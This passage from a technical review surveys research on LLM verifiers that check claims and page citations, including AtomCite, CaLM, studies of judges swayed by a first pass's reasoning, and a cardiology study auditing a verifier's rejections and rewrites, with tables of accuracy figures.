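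Rao and colleagues also sorted the verdicts into ten groups by the length of the reasoning. Accuracy was highest at medium lengths. With very short reasoning the model accepted too many claims, and with very long reasoning it rejected too many. The Gemini verifiers also became stricter when they wrote more. But Rao and colleagues point out that harder claims also tend to need longer reasoning, so the length itself may not cause the rejections.

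The type of training also mattered. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for correct verdicts and the right format, without giving it reasoning to imitate. The original Gemma model scored 52.6 after this training. For a model already trained on written reasoning, adding reinforcement learning lowered the score from 78.1 to 74.2. The model had learned to accept claims that reuse the document's wording.

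Reasoning didn't give the small model skills it lacked. On claims that required arithmetic, half of which were false, ThinknCheck was right 52.2% of the time. A version trained on extra scientific and arithmetic examples reached 61.0%.

Many current models are trained to reason at length, and users can often switch this reasoning on or off. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares the two modes for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. On questions that the models could answer by reading the prompt carefully, reasoning lowered the error rate from 2.8% to 1.1% for Sonnet and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Opus. On questions about what would happen next, it raised the error rate from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. Although the models were answering questions rather than checking candidates, comparing a candidate with a cited page is more like careful reading than prediction, so reasoning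 may help a modern verifier more than it helped Gemini 1.5.

The gain may be smaller when the verifier has no source to read. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, planted errors in factual texts and asked 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to detect them. Without access to sources, most scored between 50% and 70%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 84%. Reasoning and web search each improved detection only partly.

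### When the verifier reads the first pass's reasoning

A first pass that reasons in writing produces a long argument along with its answer. Showing this argument to the verifier might help, since it could contain a visible mistake. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, using 500 questions from each of four datasets, two factual and two mathematical. One model answered each question, and other models judged the answer with and without its reasoning. The judges had no documents and wrote no reasoning of their own.

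In one example, the question is when Toyota first came to the United States, and the reference answer is 1957. The answering model's reasoning mentions that some sources might give 1957 for the first import, but settles on 1958 as the commonly accepted answer. A judge who reads this reasoning sees both the correct date and a confident argument for the wrong one.

The next table covers factual questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Qwen3-32B wrote the answers, and 35.6% were correct. All figures are percentages, given first without the reasoning and then with it. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers, so the last two columns convert them to the verifier's error rates.

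| Judge | Answers accepted | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.8 → 93.6 | 57 → 91 | 24 → 1 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 36.6 → 82.2 | 23 → 75 | 38 → 5 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8 → 56.8 | 32 → 38 | 13 → 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 61.2 → 52.6 | 48 → 39 | 15 → 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.8 → 8.8 | 2 → 2 | 71 → 79 |

When its prompt included the reasoning, Qwen3-8B accepted nearly every answer, which made it useless as a filter. GLM-4-Z1-32B's behavior changed even more. GPT-4o's changed little, while DeepSeek-V3.1 became more selective.

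Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected most of the correct answers whether or not it saw the reasoning, possibly in part because the prompt told judges to accept only answers they were sure of. Its results also varied oddly between answering models. Without seeing the reasoning, it accepted 43% of Qwen3-8B's answers, of which only 23.2% were correct, so its figures deserve less weight than the others.

The strong judges were much easier to mislead when the reasoning came from a stronger model. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same kind of question correctly 46.4% of the time. When GPT-4o also read DeepSeek's reasoning, the share of answers it accepted rose from 52.8% to 91.6%, and its false acceptance rate rose from about 17% to 87%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false acceptance rate rose from about 12% to 63%. A capable judge is therefore not enough if the first-pass model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer.

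On easy questions, a verifier can look more accurate because it accepts more answers. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. When it judged these answers, its verdicts were right 75.2% of the time without the reasoning and 94.6% with it. But with the reasoning it accepted 99% of the answers, and accepting every answer would have been right 94% of the time.

Tu and colleagues then left the answers unchanged but added four true, irrelevant statements to the reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of answers without the statements, 18.4% when they came at the start of the reasoning, and 39.2% when they came at the end. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 91.0%, 61.0%, and 86.0%. Since the statements had no bearing on whether an answer was correct, the judges must have been reacting partly to how well the argument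 read.

These results support leaving the first pass's reasoning out of the verifier's prompt, as Scales and colleagues did. The effect may be weaker in two cases the experiment did not test: when the verifier also has the cited page and can compare the reasoning with it, and when the verifier writes its own reasoning before the verdict.

### Reasoning and the quality of the source

Even a verifier that reads a page correctly may trust a bad source. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) studied whether models notice statistics that can't be right. In one scenario, four people in a workplace chat give conflicting estimates of what share of its customers a company keeps. One, an analyst, says a study of 2,400 accounts found 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. For a sample that size, the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%.

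Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when Pradhan and Goley presented the claim alone and asked for a statistical review. The models still mostly relied on the analyst when they had to produce an estimate from the whole chat. Across three scenarios, adding impossible statistics to a description of the method increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did.

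Four of the models, three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B, could run with reasoning on or off. In both modes, impossible statistics influenced the estimate almost as much as valid ones. In three of the four, reasoning increased the influence of a detailed description of the method.

The written reasoning gives some idea of why. In the customer scenario, Opus 4.5 questioned the interval in only 15% of its reasoning texts, and it still endorsed the source in 65% of those. A verifier can evidently write down a good objection and then ignore it in its verdict. In one case, Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" and then described the same estimate as the most rigorous one.

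Warnings in the prompt helped some models, but also made them discount valid statistics. Pradhan and Goley measured a source's influence on a scale where 0 means the model follows the other sources and 1 means it adopts this source's figure. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a checklist of the exact flaws to look for lowered the influence of impossible statistics by 0.45, but also lowered that of valid ones by 0.30. They call this blanket scepticism. That seems too harsh for GPT-5.4, where the reductions were 0.22 for impossible statistics and 0.04 for valid ones.

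Verifying each candidate separately is more like reviewing a single claim than like the group chat, which is a point in its favour. But the reviewers in that test were told to look for statistical problems, while a typical verifier only decides whether the page supports the candidate. The reviewers also criticised every valid claim, so rejecting a candidate whenever the model finds fault with its source would leave no candidates. They rarely caught the subtlest flaw, a p-value too small for the design of a marketing study, and even the best reviewer, GPT-5.4, caught it only 23% of the time.

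## AtomCite: judging each claim on its cited page alone

AtomCite checks the page citations in answers about long documents, such as contracts and financial reports. It checks the claims in an answer instead of the candidate answers in a list. Its main rule is to judge whether a claim is supported using only the cited page, even if the next page contains the missing evidence. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomCite*, tested the system on three current model families. (This is a different group from Qian, Chen and Choi, who built RVR.)

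Current models often give the right answer with the wrong citation. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models questions about PDFs and had them mark the part of the page that contained the evidence. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers, but only 59.0 when the marked part also had to be right. Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 85.9 to 17.5. Marking the exact place is harder than naming a page, so models probably cite pages somewhat more accurately.

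### From a cited answer to a corrected one

Ordinary code first splits the answer into claims, usually whole sentences, and pairs each claim with the page it cites. The verifier checks each pair in two separate calls. One call gets the text that optical character recognition (OCR) software extracted from the page, and the other gets an image of the page. If only one call confirms the claim, the system normally uses the verdict from the image, because OCR tends to lose stamps, handwriting and the columns of tables. But if one call confirms the claim and the other finds it false, the system marks the claim as inconsistent.

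When a claim fails on its cited page, the system also checks up to two pages on either side. It can use these pages to suggest a better citation, but not to change the verdict on the original one. The code enforces this restriction, so it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

Finally, the system keeps supported claims, changes the page number where a nearby page has the evidence, and removes the remaining unsupported claims. It keeps inconsistent claims but adds a warning.

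### A small model that answers again from the citations

*CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system, applied a similar rule to lists. A large model answers a question with citations, then a smaller model answers the same question using only the cited documents. If the two answers agree closely enough, the system accepts the large model's answer. Otherwise it keeps the parts that both answers share, and the large model tries again with more documents. The experiments used models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, Google's text-unicorn and the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2.

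Hsu and colleagues also tested the restriction itself on QAMPARI, one of the collections used for RI2VER. Text-unicorn was the large model. All figures are percentages, and recall counts as 100% once a list has five correct answers.

| What the small model reads | Answer precision | Answer recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second model | 26.3 | 21.4 | 25.5 |
| Everything the large model read | 28.2 | 23.3 | 25.2 |
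| Only the cited documents | 30.3 | 22.8 | 28.5 |

Restricting the small model to the cited documents raised answer precision by about 2 points and citation precision by about 3, but lowered recall by half a point. The first row is less comparable because without a second model, the system never reads more documents.

Under this rule, a wrong answer can pass the check if the first pass cites only favourable passages, as one of the worked examples shows. The question is which films John Carpenter both directed and composed the music for. In the first round, the large model lists *Assault on Precinct 13*, *Halloween* and *The Thing*. A cited passage names *The Thing* as one of the films he didn't score, and the small model leaves it out. It also leaves out *Halloween*, which is a correct answer. In the second round, the large model lists *The Thing* again but cites a different passage, which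 names Carpenter's classic films and mentions that he composed most of his films' music. The small model now confirms *The Thing*. The contradicting passage was still in the large model's prompt, but the small model wasn't given it because the large model hadn't cited it.

Using a different model as the verifier helped slightly. With GPT-3.5 as the large model, answer precision was 26.7% when Tulu 2 checked the answers and 24.4% when GPT-3.5 checked them itself. *When Does a Second Model Help?* reports a larger difference for newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the planted errors in two reviews of its own work, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The combination wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. In AtomCite's tests, Claude was 4 to 6 points worse at catching errors by its own model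 family, but GPT was not worse at catching errors by its own.

### Injected errors and natural ones

Qian and colleagues built two test sets from scanned forms, letters, reports and tables. The first has 928 claims with known labels:

| Type of claim | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct, with the right page | 318 |
| Correct, with the wrong page | 362 |
| Correct, with an unsupported addition | 113 |
| Made up | 82 |
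| Correct except for a changed name or value | 53 |

They started with 1,000 claims. A program searched each document to make sure, for example, that a changed value didn't appear elsewhere. They discarded the 72 claims that failed.

For the second set, six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI answered questions with page citations. A program collected 2,468 claims that contained the right answer but cited a page missing from the reference list. These natural errors are therefore misplaced citations. A list filter mainly has to catch wrong answers, and only the injected set tests this, with 135 claims that are made up or contain a changed value.

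Two people checked 914 of the 2,468 natural cases, the ones where at least one tested system disagreed with the automatic label. They saw the claim and the page, but no verdicts or labels. The other 1,554 kept their automatic labels after a check of 50 found no mistakes. The final set has 1,909 real errors and 450 claims that the cited page does support. Qian and colleagues left out the remaining 109 cases because the two people disagreed on them.

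These figures, together with the number of claims each model produced, suggest that about 40% of the claims containing a right answer cited a page that didn't fully support them.

### One call, one transcript or separate checks

The table compares AtomCite with two other methods on the injected set. In the direct method, a single call judges the claim. In the transcript method, the model goes through AtomCite's steps in one conversation, using at least as much computation as AtomCite. All three methods use page images. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the number of correct citations.

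| Method | Model | Accuracy | Correct citations accepted | Wrong citations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 81.4% | 9% |
| Direct | Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.8% | 90.6% | 23% |
| Direct | GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.4% | 94.7% | 15% |
| Transcript | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 75.2% | 6% |
| Transcript | Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.1% | 83.3% | 8% |
| Transcript | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.6% | 85.8% | 7% |
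| AtomCite | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.7% | 90.4% | 5% |
| AtomCite | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 90.4% | 6% |
| AtomCite | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 91.0% | 6% |

With a direct call, GPT and Claude were too lenient. They accepted 14.9% and 22.8% of the wrong citations, compared with 5–6% in AtomCite.

The transcript method was 2.5 to 6.2 points less accurate than AtomCite on the claims that both methods scored. It accepted only slightly more wrong citations but rejected many more correct ones. With Gemini, AtomCite gave about 57 more right verdicts, about 48 of them on correct citations. The smallest gap, for GPT, is no longer statistically significant if AtomCite's inconsistent verdicts count as errors.

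On the natural errors, the transcript method was also more lenient. It missed 4–13% of them, while AtomCite missed 1–3%.

AtomCite also works with cheaper models. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each scored between 93.0% and 93.5% with it on the injected set, at about a third of the price of the larger models.

### How much of the gain comes from separate judgement

This experiment tests per-candidate verification only indirectly, because none of the methods seems to judge several claims together. Qian and colleagues count one call per claim for the direct method and 3.5 for the transcript. The experiment therefore compares ways of checking a single claim, and it can't measure how much the other claims in an answer would affect the verdict.

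The methods also differ in what the model sees when it gives its verdict. In both the direct call and the transcript, the model can report that the evidence is on another page, so both evidently include nearby pages. One claim names the "Nutrition Foundation" as the foundation at the bottom of the cited page, but the footer names a different organisation. With the transcript method, the model accepted this claim after reasoning about neighbouring pages. It can't make this mistake in a separate call that contains only the cited page, which is an argument for restricting the evidence.

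AtomCite's advantage also depends on its rule that the image verdict overrides the transcript verdict when the two differ. Qian and colleagues chose this rule before scoring any results, so they didn't fit it to the test. When they replaced it with a rule that takes the more negative of the two verdicts, Gemini's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 86.3%, slightly below both the direct call and the transcript, so separate calls alone don't explain the gain.

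The AtomCite paper also reports tests on plain text, which bear more directly on whether judging claims separately helps. They used a text-only version of AtomCite on five public collections of model-written text, with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, two small models from 2024 that are now old. Compared with one model call that judged the whole input, AtomCite raised every score by 1.4 to 21.7 points. On another collection, where each input was already a single claim, it scored 2.6 points lower than one call. This suggests that the gain comes from judging the parts of a long text separately, and that the extra steps don't help with a single claim.

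Part of that gain may come from how AtomCite combines its verdicts. On one of the five collections, its F1 was 14.8 points higher than the direct call's for whole summaries, but 4.7 points lower for single sentences. Checking every part gives the system more chances to catch a bad summary, even if its individual verdicts are no better.

Xie and Alanwar still provide the more direct evidence on shared prompts. They also edited the text of a batch while a model was grading it. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of its later decisions, and replacing the other items' texts changed 9–26%, so hiding earlier verdicts is not enough to make judgements independent. Voting across many batches doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the majority of fifteen random batches still disagreed with separate grading on 8.4–17.8% of decisions. Changing the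 batch had less effect on the largest models tested, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, than on smaller ones, so the effect may be weaker in models like Claude Opus 4.8.

### Splitting claims into smaller facts

AtomCite checks each claim as a whole. Qian and colleagues also tried splitting claims into smaller facts and accepting a claim only if every fact passed. This lowered overall accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points. Accuracy barely changed on the 724 claims with only one fact, but fell by 6.5 to 7.6 points on the 203 claims with more.

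AtomCite attributes the loss to errors that add up when every fact in a claim has to pass. Its figures suggest that this explains only part of the loss. The last column shows how many correct claims the verifier would reject if each fact had an independent 10% chance of failing the check.

| Facts in the claim | Correct claims rejected | Expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| One | about 10% | 10% |
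| Two | about 31% | 19% |
| Three or more | about 79% | 27% for three facts |

At that rate, claims would have to contain about fifteen facts each for the verifier to reject 79% of the correct ones. So the separate facts must be harder to verify than the original sentence, or splitting must introduce errors.

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) examined cases where splitting a claim turned a right verdict into a wrong one. Some parts contained pronouns with no clear reference. Others had lost a cause or a comparison, or changed in meaning. *DecMetrics* (2025) also reports a slight drop in performance when every fact needs support, and suggests that minor, hard-to-verify details can cause a whole claim to be judged unsupported.

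The effect of splitting also depends on the strength of the verifier. Hu and colleagues found that, on claims from Wikipedia, splitting raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weak verifier, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of MiniCheck, a stronger one, from 80.0% to 71.1%. A strong verifier can already handle the whole sentence, so simpler parts help it little, and splitting still introduces errors.

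This helps explain why splitting worked for RI2VER, which had a small verifier and searched for a separate passage for most conditions, whereas AtomCite compares all the facts with the same page. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) similarly finds that splitting helps when each part has its own matching evidence and the verdicts are reliable. Otherwise, it can make no difference or do harm.

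Splitting also helped in *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which checked whether peer reviewers' comments misstate what a paper says. Jev, a cheap model that returns only a probability, did no better than chance on whole comments about language-processing papers, ranking a wrong comment below a correct one in 49.9% of pairs. When GPT-5.5 first rewrote each comment as separate statements, without reading the paper, Jev's score rose to 63.1%. GPT-5.5 reached 63.2% when it read the whole paper for every comment, at four times the cost.

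Song and colleagues score each comment by its weakest statement, much like AtomCite's requirement that every fact pass. But their measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not reveal a verifier that rejects too many comments overall, which was the problem with splitting in AtomCite.

### Reading the page as text or as an image

Verifiers that read only the OCR text were far too strict on scanned pages. On the natural set, they caught 99.7–99.8% of the errors but also rejected 44–49% of the 450 supported claims. For example, one claim gives the polyunsaturated fat content of safflower, which appears in a table on the cited page. The OCR text had lost the table's columns, so a text-only verifier rejected the claim. AtomCite accepted it because it could see the table.

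Better OCR software only partly solved the problem. With plain extracted text, it raised the share of correct citations accepted on the injected set from 59–64% to 70–74%. The share with images was 90–91%.

The problem should be much smaller for web pages and other documents that are already text. On a separate plain-text legal test, AtomCite's accuracy was between 92.3% and 92.7%, and Qian and colleagues found little difference between the methods they compared.

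### How wrong labels reversed the ranking

Automatic labeling marked all 2,468 candidate natural errors as errors, so a verifier that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. Before anyone checked the candidates by hand, the text-only verifier looked best because it flagged 89–90% of them, compared with 79–82% for AtomCite and 70–79% for the transcript method.

Many labels were wrong because evidence for a claim can appear on several pages and the reference list didn't include them all. When AtomCite correctly accepted such a claim, the automatic score counted it as a mistake. After the human check, AtomCite had the highest accuracy, at 96.5–97.1%. The text-only verifier scored 90.3–91.4% and the transcript method 87.7–94.6%.

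The corrected labels may still favour AtomCite somewhat. In 443 of the 450 supported cases, people checked the claim because at least one model running AtomCite had accepted it. They were much less likely to check correct claims that every system rejected, so AtomCite's measured false rejection rate of 5–12% on this set is probably too low. A check of 50 unexamined labels found no mistakes, but such a small sample is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, AtomCite's false rejection rate would be 24–30%, still lower than the other systems'. The injected set doesn't have this selection problem, and AtomCite rejected 9–10% of the correct citations there.

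Other collections have similar problems with labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking collections. They found that 6.7% were labeled wrongly and another 9.1% were ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine verifiers, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Seo and colleagues also used models to choose which examples people should inspect, so they may have missed errors that those models shared.

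### Acting on the verdicts

On the injected set, AtomCite raised the share of correct citations from 34.3% to between 87.0% and 89.9%, depending on the model. It kept about 92% of the claims that already had the right page.

That retention figure leaves out the 362 correct claims that had a wrong page number. For 251 of them, the right page was within two pages of the cited one, and AtomCite found it in about 68–73% of those cases. Including the claims that already cited the right page, the test began with 680 fully correct claims, and roughly 68–70% of them ended up in the corrected answers with the right page. AtomCite removed the others or gave them a wrong page. In a version that split claims into facts, citation precision after correction fell from 91.8% to 86.9% as the search widened from one page on either side to five.

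The large rise in precision also depends on the artificial mix of citations, which has almost two wrong ones for every right one. If 900 of 1,000 citations were right to begin with and Claude's error rates stayed the same, the verifier would reject about 94 wrong citations and 86 right ones.

Qian and colleagues limit their conclusions to a closed set of documents. The system already has the document and only has to check whether a page supports a claim, so it avoids most of the search failures that made RI2VER lose correct answers. The main tests used only scans of English business and legal documents.

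AtomCite's most important limit for list questions is its poor performance on short answers. In two small tests with single-fact answers, it did much worse than one direct call. F1 fell from 65.2% to 43.0% in one test, and accuracy fell from 75.3% to 57.6% in the other. Most of the wrong answers it missed were phrases copied from the passage, so the passage appeared to support them. AtomCite compares the claim with the page without using the question, so any page that mentions Renée Longy would support the bare answer "Renée Longy", whether or not she taught at Curtis. A list verifier therefore needs either the question, as in QUEST-LOFT, or a full statement such as "Renée Longy taught at the Curtis Institute of Music", as in RI2VER.

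## A cardiology study that audited the verifier's own mistakes

AtomCite rejected 9–10% of the correct citations in its main test. Most experiments report only a figure like that. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) checked all 606 of a verifier's rejections by hand and tracked what happened to each claim afterwards. They found that fewer than half of the rejections had caught a real error.

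### From a remembered answer to a corrected one

The 160 questions cover four European Society of Cardiology guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. Half are about the newest guideline, which covers heart valve disease. One hundred questions are about how a guideline applies to a patient from a published case report, and the other 60 are about facts such as thresholds. The guidelines consist largely of numbers and graded recommendations, so an auditor can usually check a claim against a single table row.

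GPT-5.4 answers each question from memory in six or seven sentences. The prompt calls for specific answers without hedging. GPT-4.1-mini, a much cheaper model from 2025, splits the answer into single claims and sets aside those about the individual patient, which no general guideline can confirm. For each remaining claim, a search program fetches the five most similar passages from the guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini then acts as the verifier and labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable based on these passages alone.

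If it refutes any claims, GPT-5.4 receives them with a one-sentence reason for each and rewrites the answer. The system splits and checks the new version the same way, for up to three rounds of correction.

GPT-5.4 cites no evidence here, so the system retrieves passages for each claim afterwards. A verdict can therefore be wrong because the search found a passage about a different group of patients, or because the verifier misread the passage. The system leaves unverifiable claims in the answer, whereas RI2VER dropped candidates that lacked evidence.

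Masimov and colleagues ran every question three times with each of four search settings, for a total of 1,920 runs. The settings differ in how finely they split the guidelines and in whether the search covers all four guidelines, only the relevant one, or only the relevant section.

### What the 606 rejections contained

The table covers every claim that the verifier refuted in its first check of an answer.

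| What the audit found | Rejections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real error, which contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| A verifier mistake: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| A claim that is correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| A claim that follows another version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

The precision of rejections, the share of rejected claims that are real errors, ranged from 44.7% to 50.6% across the four search settings. Counting every rejection as an error would have given about twice the true number of errors.

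Precision was highest when the search covered only the relevant section, which suggests that some wrong rejections came from passages about another context. But the system identified that section from a label added when each question was created, and a doctor typing a question wouldn't usually supply one.

The audit labels are somewhat uncertain. A practising internist, one of the paper's three authors, reviewed the claims that the audit had provisionally marked as real errors. She confirmed 59 of the 62 distinct claims and reclassified three. She did not review the 235 supposed verifier mistakes. GPT-5.4, which judged all the rejections again, also refuted 113 of those 235. If the audit was wrong about all 113, which is an extreme assumption, precision would be 66% instead of 47%.

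The 37 claims from another version are also hard to classify. Masimov and colleagues do not count them as real errors when calculating precision, but they do count three such claims as real errors in final answers. If all 37 count as errors, precision is 53%.

Polat and colleagues found a more extreme case of this problem in their chemistry tests. Their checker flagged 116 band gaps, which determine how well a material conducts electricity, but 107 of them were correct. The models had given measured values, while the database held calculated ones, which run lower. Unless a verifier is told which edition or kind of value the user wants, it will reject correct answers even if it reads the evidence accurately.

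Most of the 59 confirmed errors were small departures from the guideline. Twenty-five had a wrong number, and 14 had the wrong strength or logic, such as "is recommended" where the guideline has "should be considered". Only six attributed something to a part of the guideline that doesn't contain it. Small differences are hard for a verifier to catch because the wrong claim and the right passage share nearly all their words.

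### One run misses most of the known errors

In a single run, the verifier caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 confirmed errors, depending on the search setting. At least one of three runs rejected 71–80% of them. With each setting, more than half of the errors caught were rejected in only one of the three runs, and about 12% were rejected in all three.

As estimates of the verifier's recall, these percentages are biased upward, because they cover only the 59 errors that it rejected at least once and leave out any that it always accepted. There may also be a downward bias. GPT-5.4 seems to have written a new answer for each run, although the paper's descriptions differ on this. If it did, some runs were counted as missing an error that their answer didn't contain.

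Still, the verifier model is known to give inconsistent verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.9% of its verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same question. The figure was 7.9% when temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero. The verdict never changed on ten questions, but on one, 56% of verdicts differed from the most common one. Yagubyan deliberately made the test hard by choosing answers of similar quality. Judging an answer that gets a threshold wrong by a few units may be just as hard.

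More capable models are also inconsistent. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature zero. It was consistent on 40 pairs, but on the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. Pavlíček and colleagues found that identical fact-checking requests could get different verdicts. The verdicts varied less when a single loaded copy of the model handled all the requests.

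Masimov and colleagues recommend running the check three times, since it costs only a few cents more per question. But repeated runs also accumulate wrong rejections, and the paper does not report the precision of the three-run method. Over all settings and runs, the verifier rejected 160 distinct claims, of which 59 were real errors, so rejecting every claim that any check rejected would have a precision of 37%.

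Agreement between checks is a better signal, though a limited one. Claims the verifier rejected under all four search settings were real errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% for claims it rejected under only one. But 18 of the 55 claims rejected under all four settings were verifier mistakes, since repeating a check can't remove a mistake the verifier makes every time.

### How rewriting spoils correct claims

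When the verifier rejects a correct claim, GPT-5.4 is told to fix it. It can leave the claim unchanged, weaken it, or make it false. The next table shows what happened to the distinct claims.

| Outcome | 59 real errors | 75 correct claims, wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the final answer | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
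| Still rejected after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

Rewriting fixed about two thirds of the real errors and spoiled a fifth of the correct claims. Of the 18 claims that were correct only according to another source, 11 ended up weaker, which is safe but gives the reader less information.

The process ended with no remaining objections from the verifier in 85–95% of cases, depending on the search setting. These answers aren't necessarily correct, because the verifier may have stopped objecting to a vague claim or missed a wrong one.

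The verifier still rejected 76 claims in the final answers. Of these, 27 were not real errors. Of the 49 real errors, rewriting had failed to remove 26 and had introduced 17 (35%). The remaining six were new errors or claims from another guideline version.

Correction may have done harm in more than these 17 cases, since the paper elsewhere reports 44 first-pass rejections where it did. The gap may exist because the verifier accepted many of the damaged claims when it rechecked them.

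Polat and colleagues give a formula for when correction pays. Let e be the share of claims that are wrong beforehand, d the share of those that the checker catches, and s the share of caught errors that the rewrite fixes. Let q be the share of correct claims that the checker wrongly rejects, and b the share of those that the rewrite spoils. Afterwards, the share of wrong claims is

e(1 − ds) + (1 − e)qb

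The first term covers the errors that remain, and the second covers the new ones. If nearly every claim is correct to begin with, there are few errors to fix, and the new errors can outnumber the ones fixed.

By this count, rewriting reduces the cardiology system's errors overall. Out of 100 rejections, about 47 are real errors, and at the rates in the table rewriting fixes about 30 of them. Another 39 are verifier mistakes, and rewriting introduces errors in about 8 of those. At these rates, rewriting would reduce the number of errors as long as at least roughly a quarter of the rejections were right.

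The share of errors fixed depends on what the rewriting model receives. Polat and colleagues' models received the correct value from a database and fixed most flagged errors, while GPT-5.4 received only the verifier's short reason. With no outside source, the chemistry models changed 55 correct formation energies to wrong ones and corrected 35 wrong ones.

### Dropping a claim instead

A list filter that wrongly rejects a candidate loses a correct answer, but it can't turn it into a false one. Dropping the same 100 rejected claims would remove all 47 real errors instead of fixing 30, but it would also remove the other 53 claims, most of them correct.

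By the F1 rule, dropping these answers from a list would lower F1, since dropping can help only if at most 50% of the dropped answers are correct. If claims from another guideline version count as wrong, 47% of the dropped answers are correct, and dropping them would at best leave F1 roughly unchanged. F1 is probably the wrong measure for medical advice, since a false threshold can do more harm than a missing one. But deleting a sentence can also be dangerous, for example if the sentence limits a recommendation.

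*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared deletion with rewriting on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. One claim was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source includes the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removes both facts, while rewriting gives "She could face 15 years in prison".

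A third option was to replace the claim with text from the source, but this can fail badly. In one case, the program replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu.

Deletion kept 64% of the text and rewriting kept 80%. Three models, all now old, judged the results. According to Qwen 2.5 32B, deletion lowered the share of answers with unsupported content by 39 percentage points and rewriting lowered it by 28. According to Gemma 2 27B, the reductions were only 4 and 1.5 points. Deletion removed the most unsupported content according to all three judges, but they also flagged 74–98% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the amounts.

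In this experiment, a program blocked any rewrite containing a number, date or name missing from the source, and the verifier then checked the text again. Only 913 of 1,686 proposed rewrites passed. The cardiology system lacked this safeguard. A similar check on numbers might have prevented some of the damage to its answers, since many of the errors are wrong thresholds.

### Errors the verifier accepted

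Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%. This counts only errors that the verifier was still rejecting at the end, not those it accepted, so it is much too low an estimate of how often the answers are wrong.

To estimate what the verifier had missed, the internist reviewed 100 claims it had accepted in the first check, without seeing any model's verdict. She found five errors. One claim put the threshold for one kind of rapid heart rhythm at 175 beats per minute, where the guideline has 170. Another replaced the guideline's "should be considered" with "is recommended" for a treatment.

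The sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed. After correcting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims are wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. That is roughly 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims, with an interval from 95 to 963.

If each of the 450 errors was in a different answer, 24% of the 1,920 answers would contain an error that the verifier had accepted, with the interval running from 5% to 50%. The share is lower if some answers contain several errors. Rewriting targets only rejected claims, so most of these errors probably survived into the final answers.

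The paper also describes the reduction in errors as "roughly an order of magnitude", from 284 to 32, but this compares 284 claims with 32 answers. The number of claims with errors fell from 284 to 49, or about sixfold. Adding the estimated 450 accepted errors to both counts gives a fall from about 735 to 500, or roughly a third. Across the interval for that estimate, the reduction ranges from a fifth to three fifths. That is still useful, especially if the remaining errors are mostly small, as all five in the sample were.

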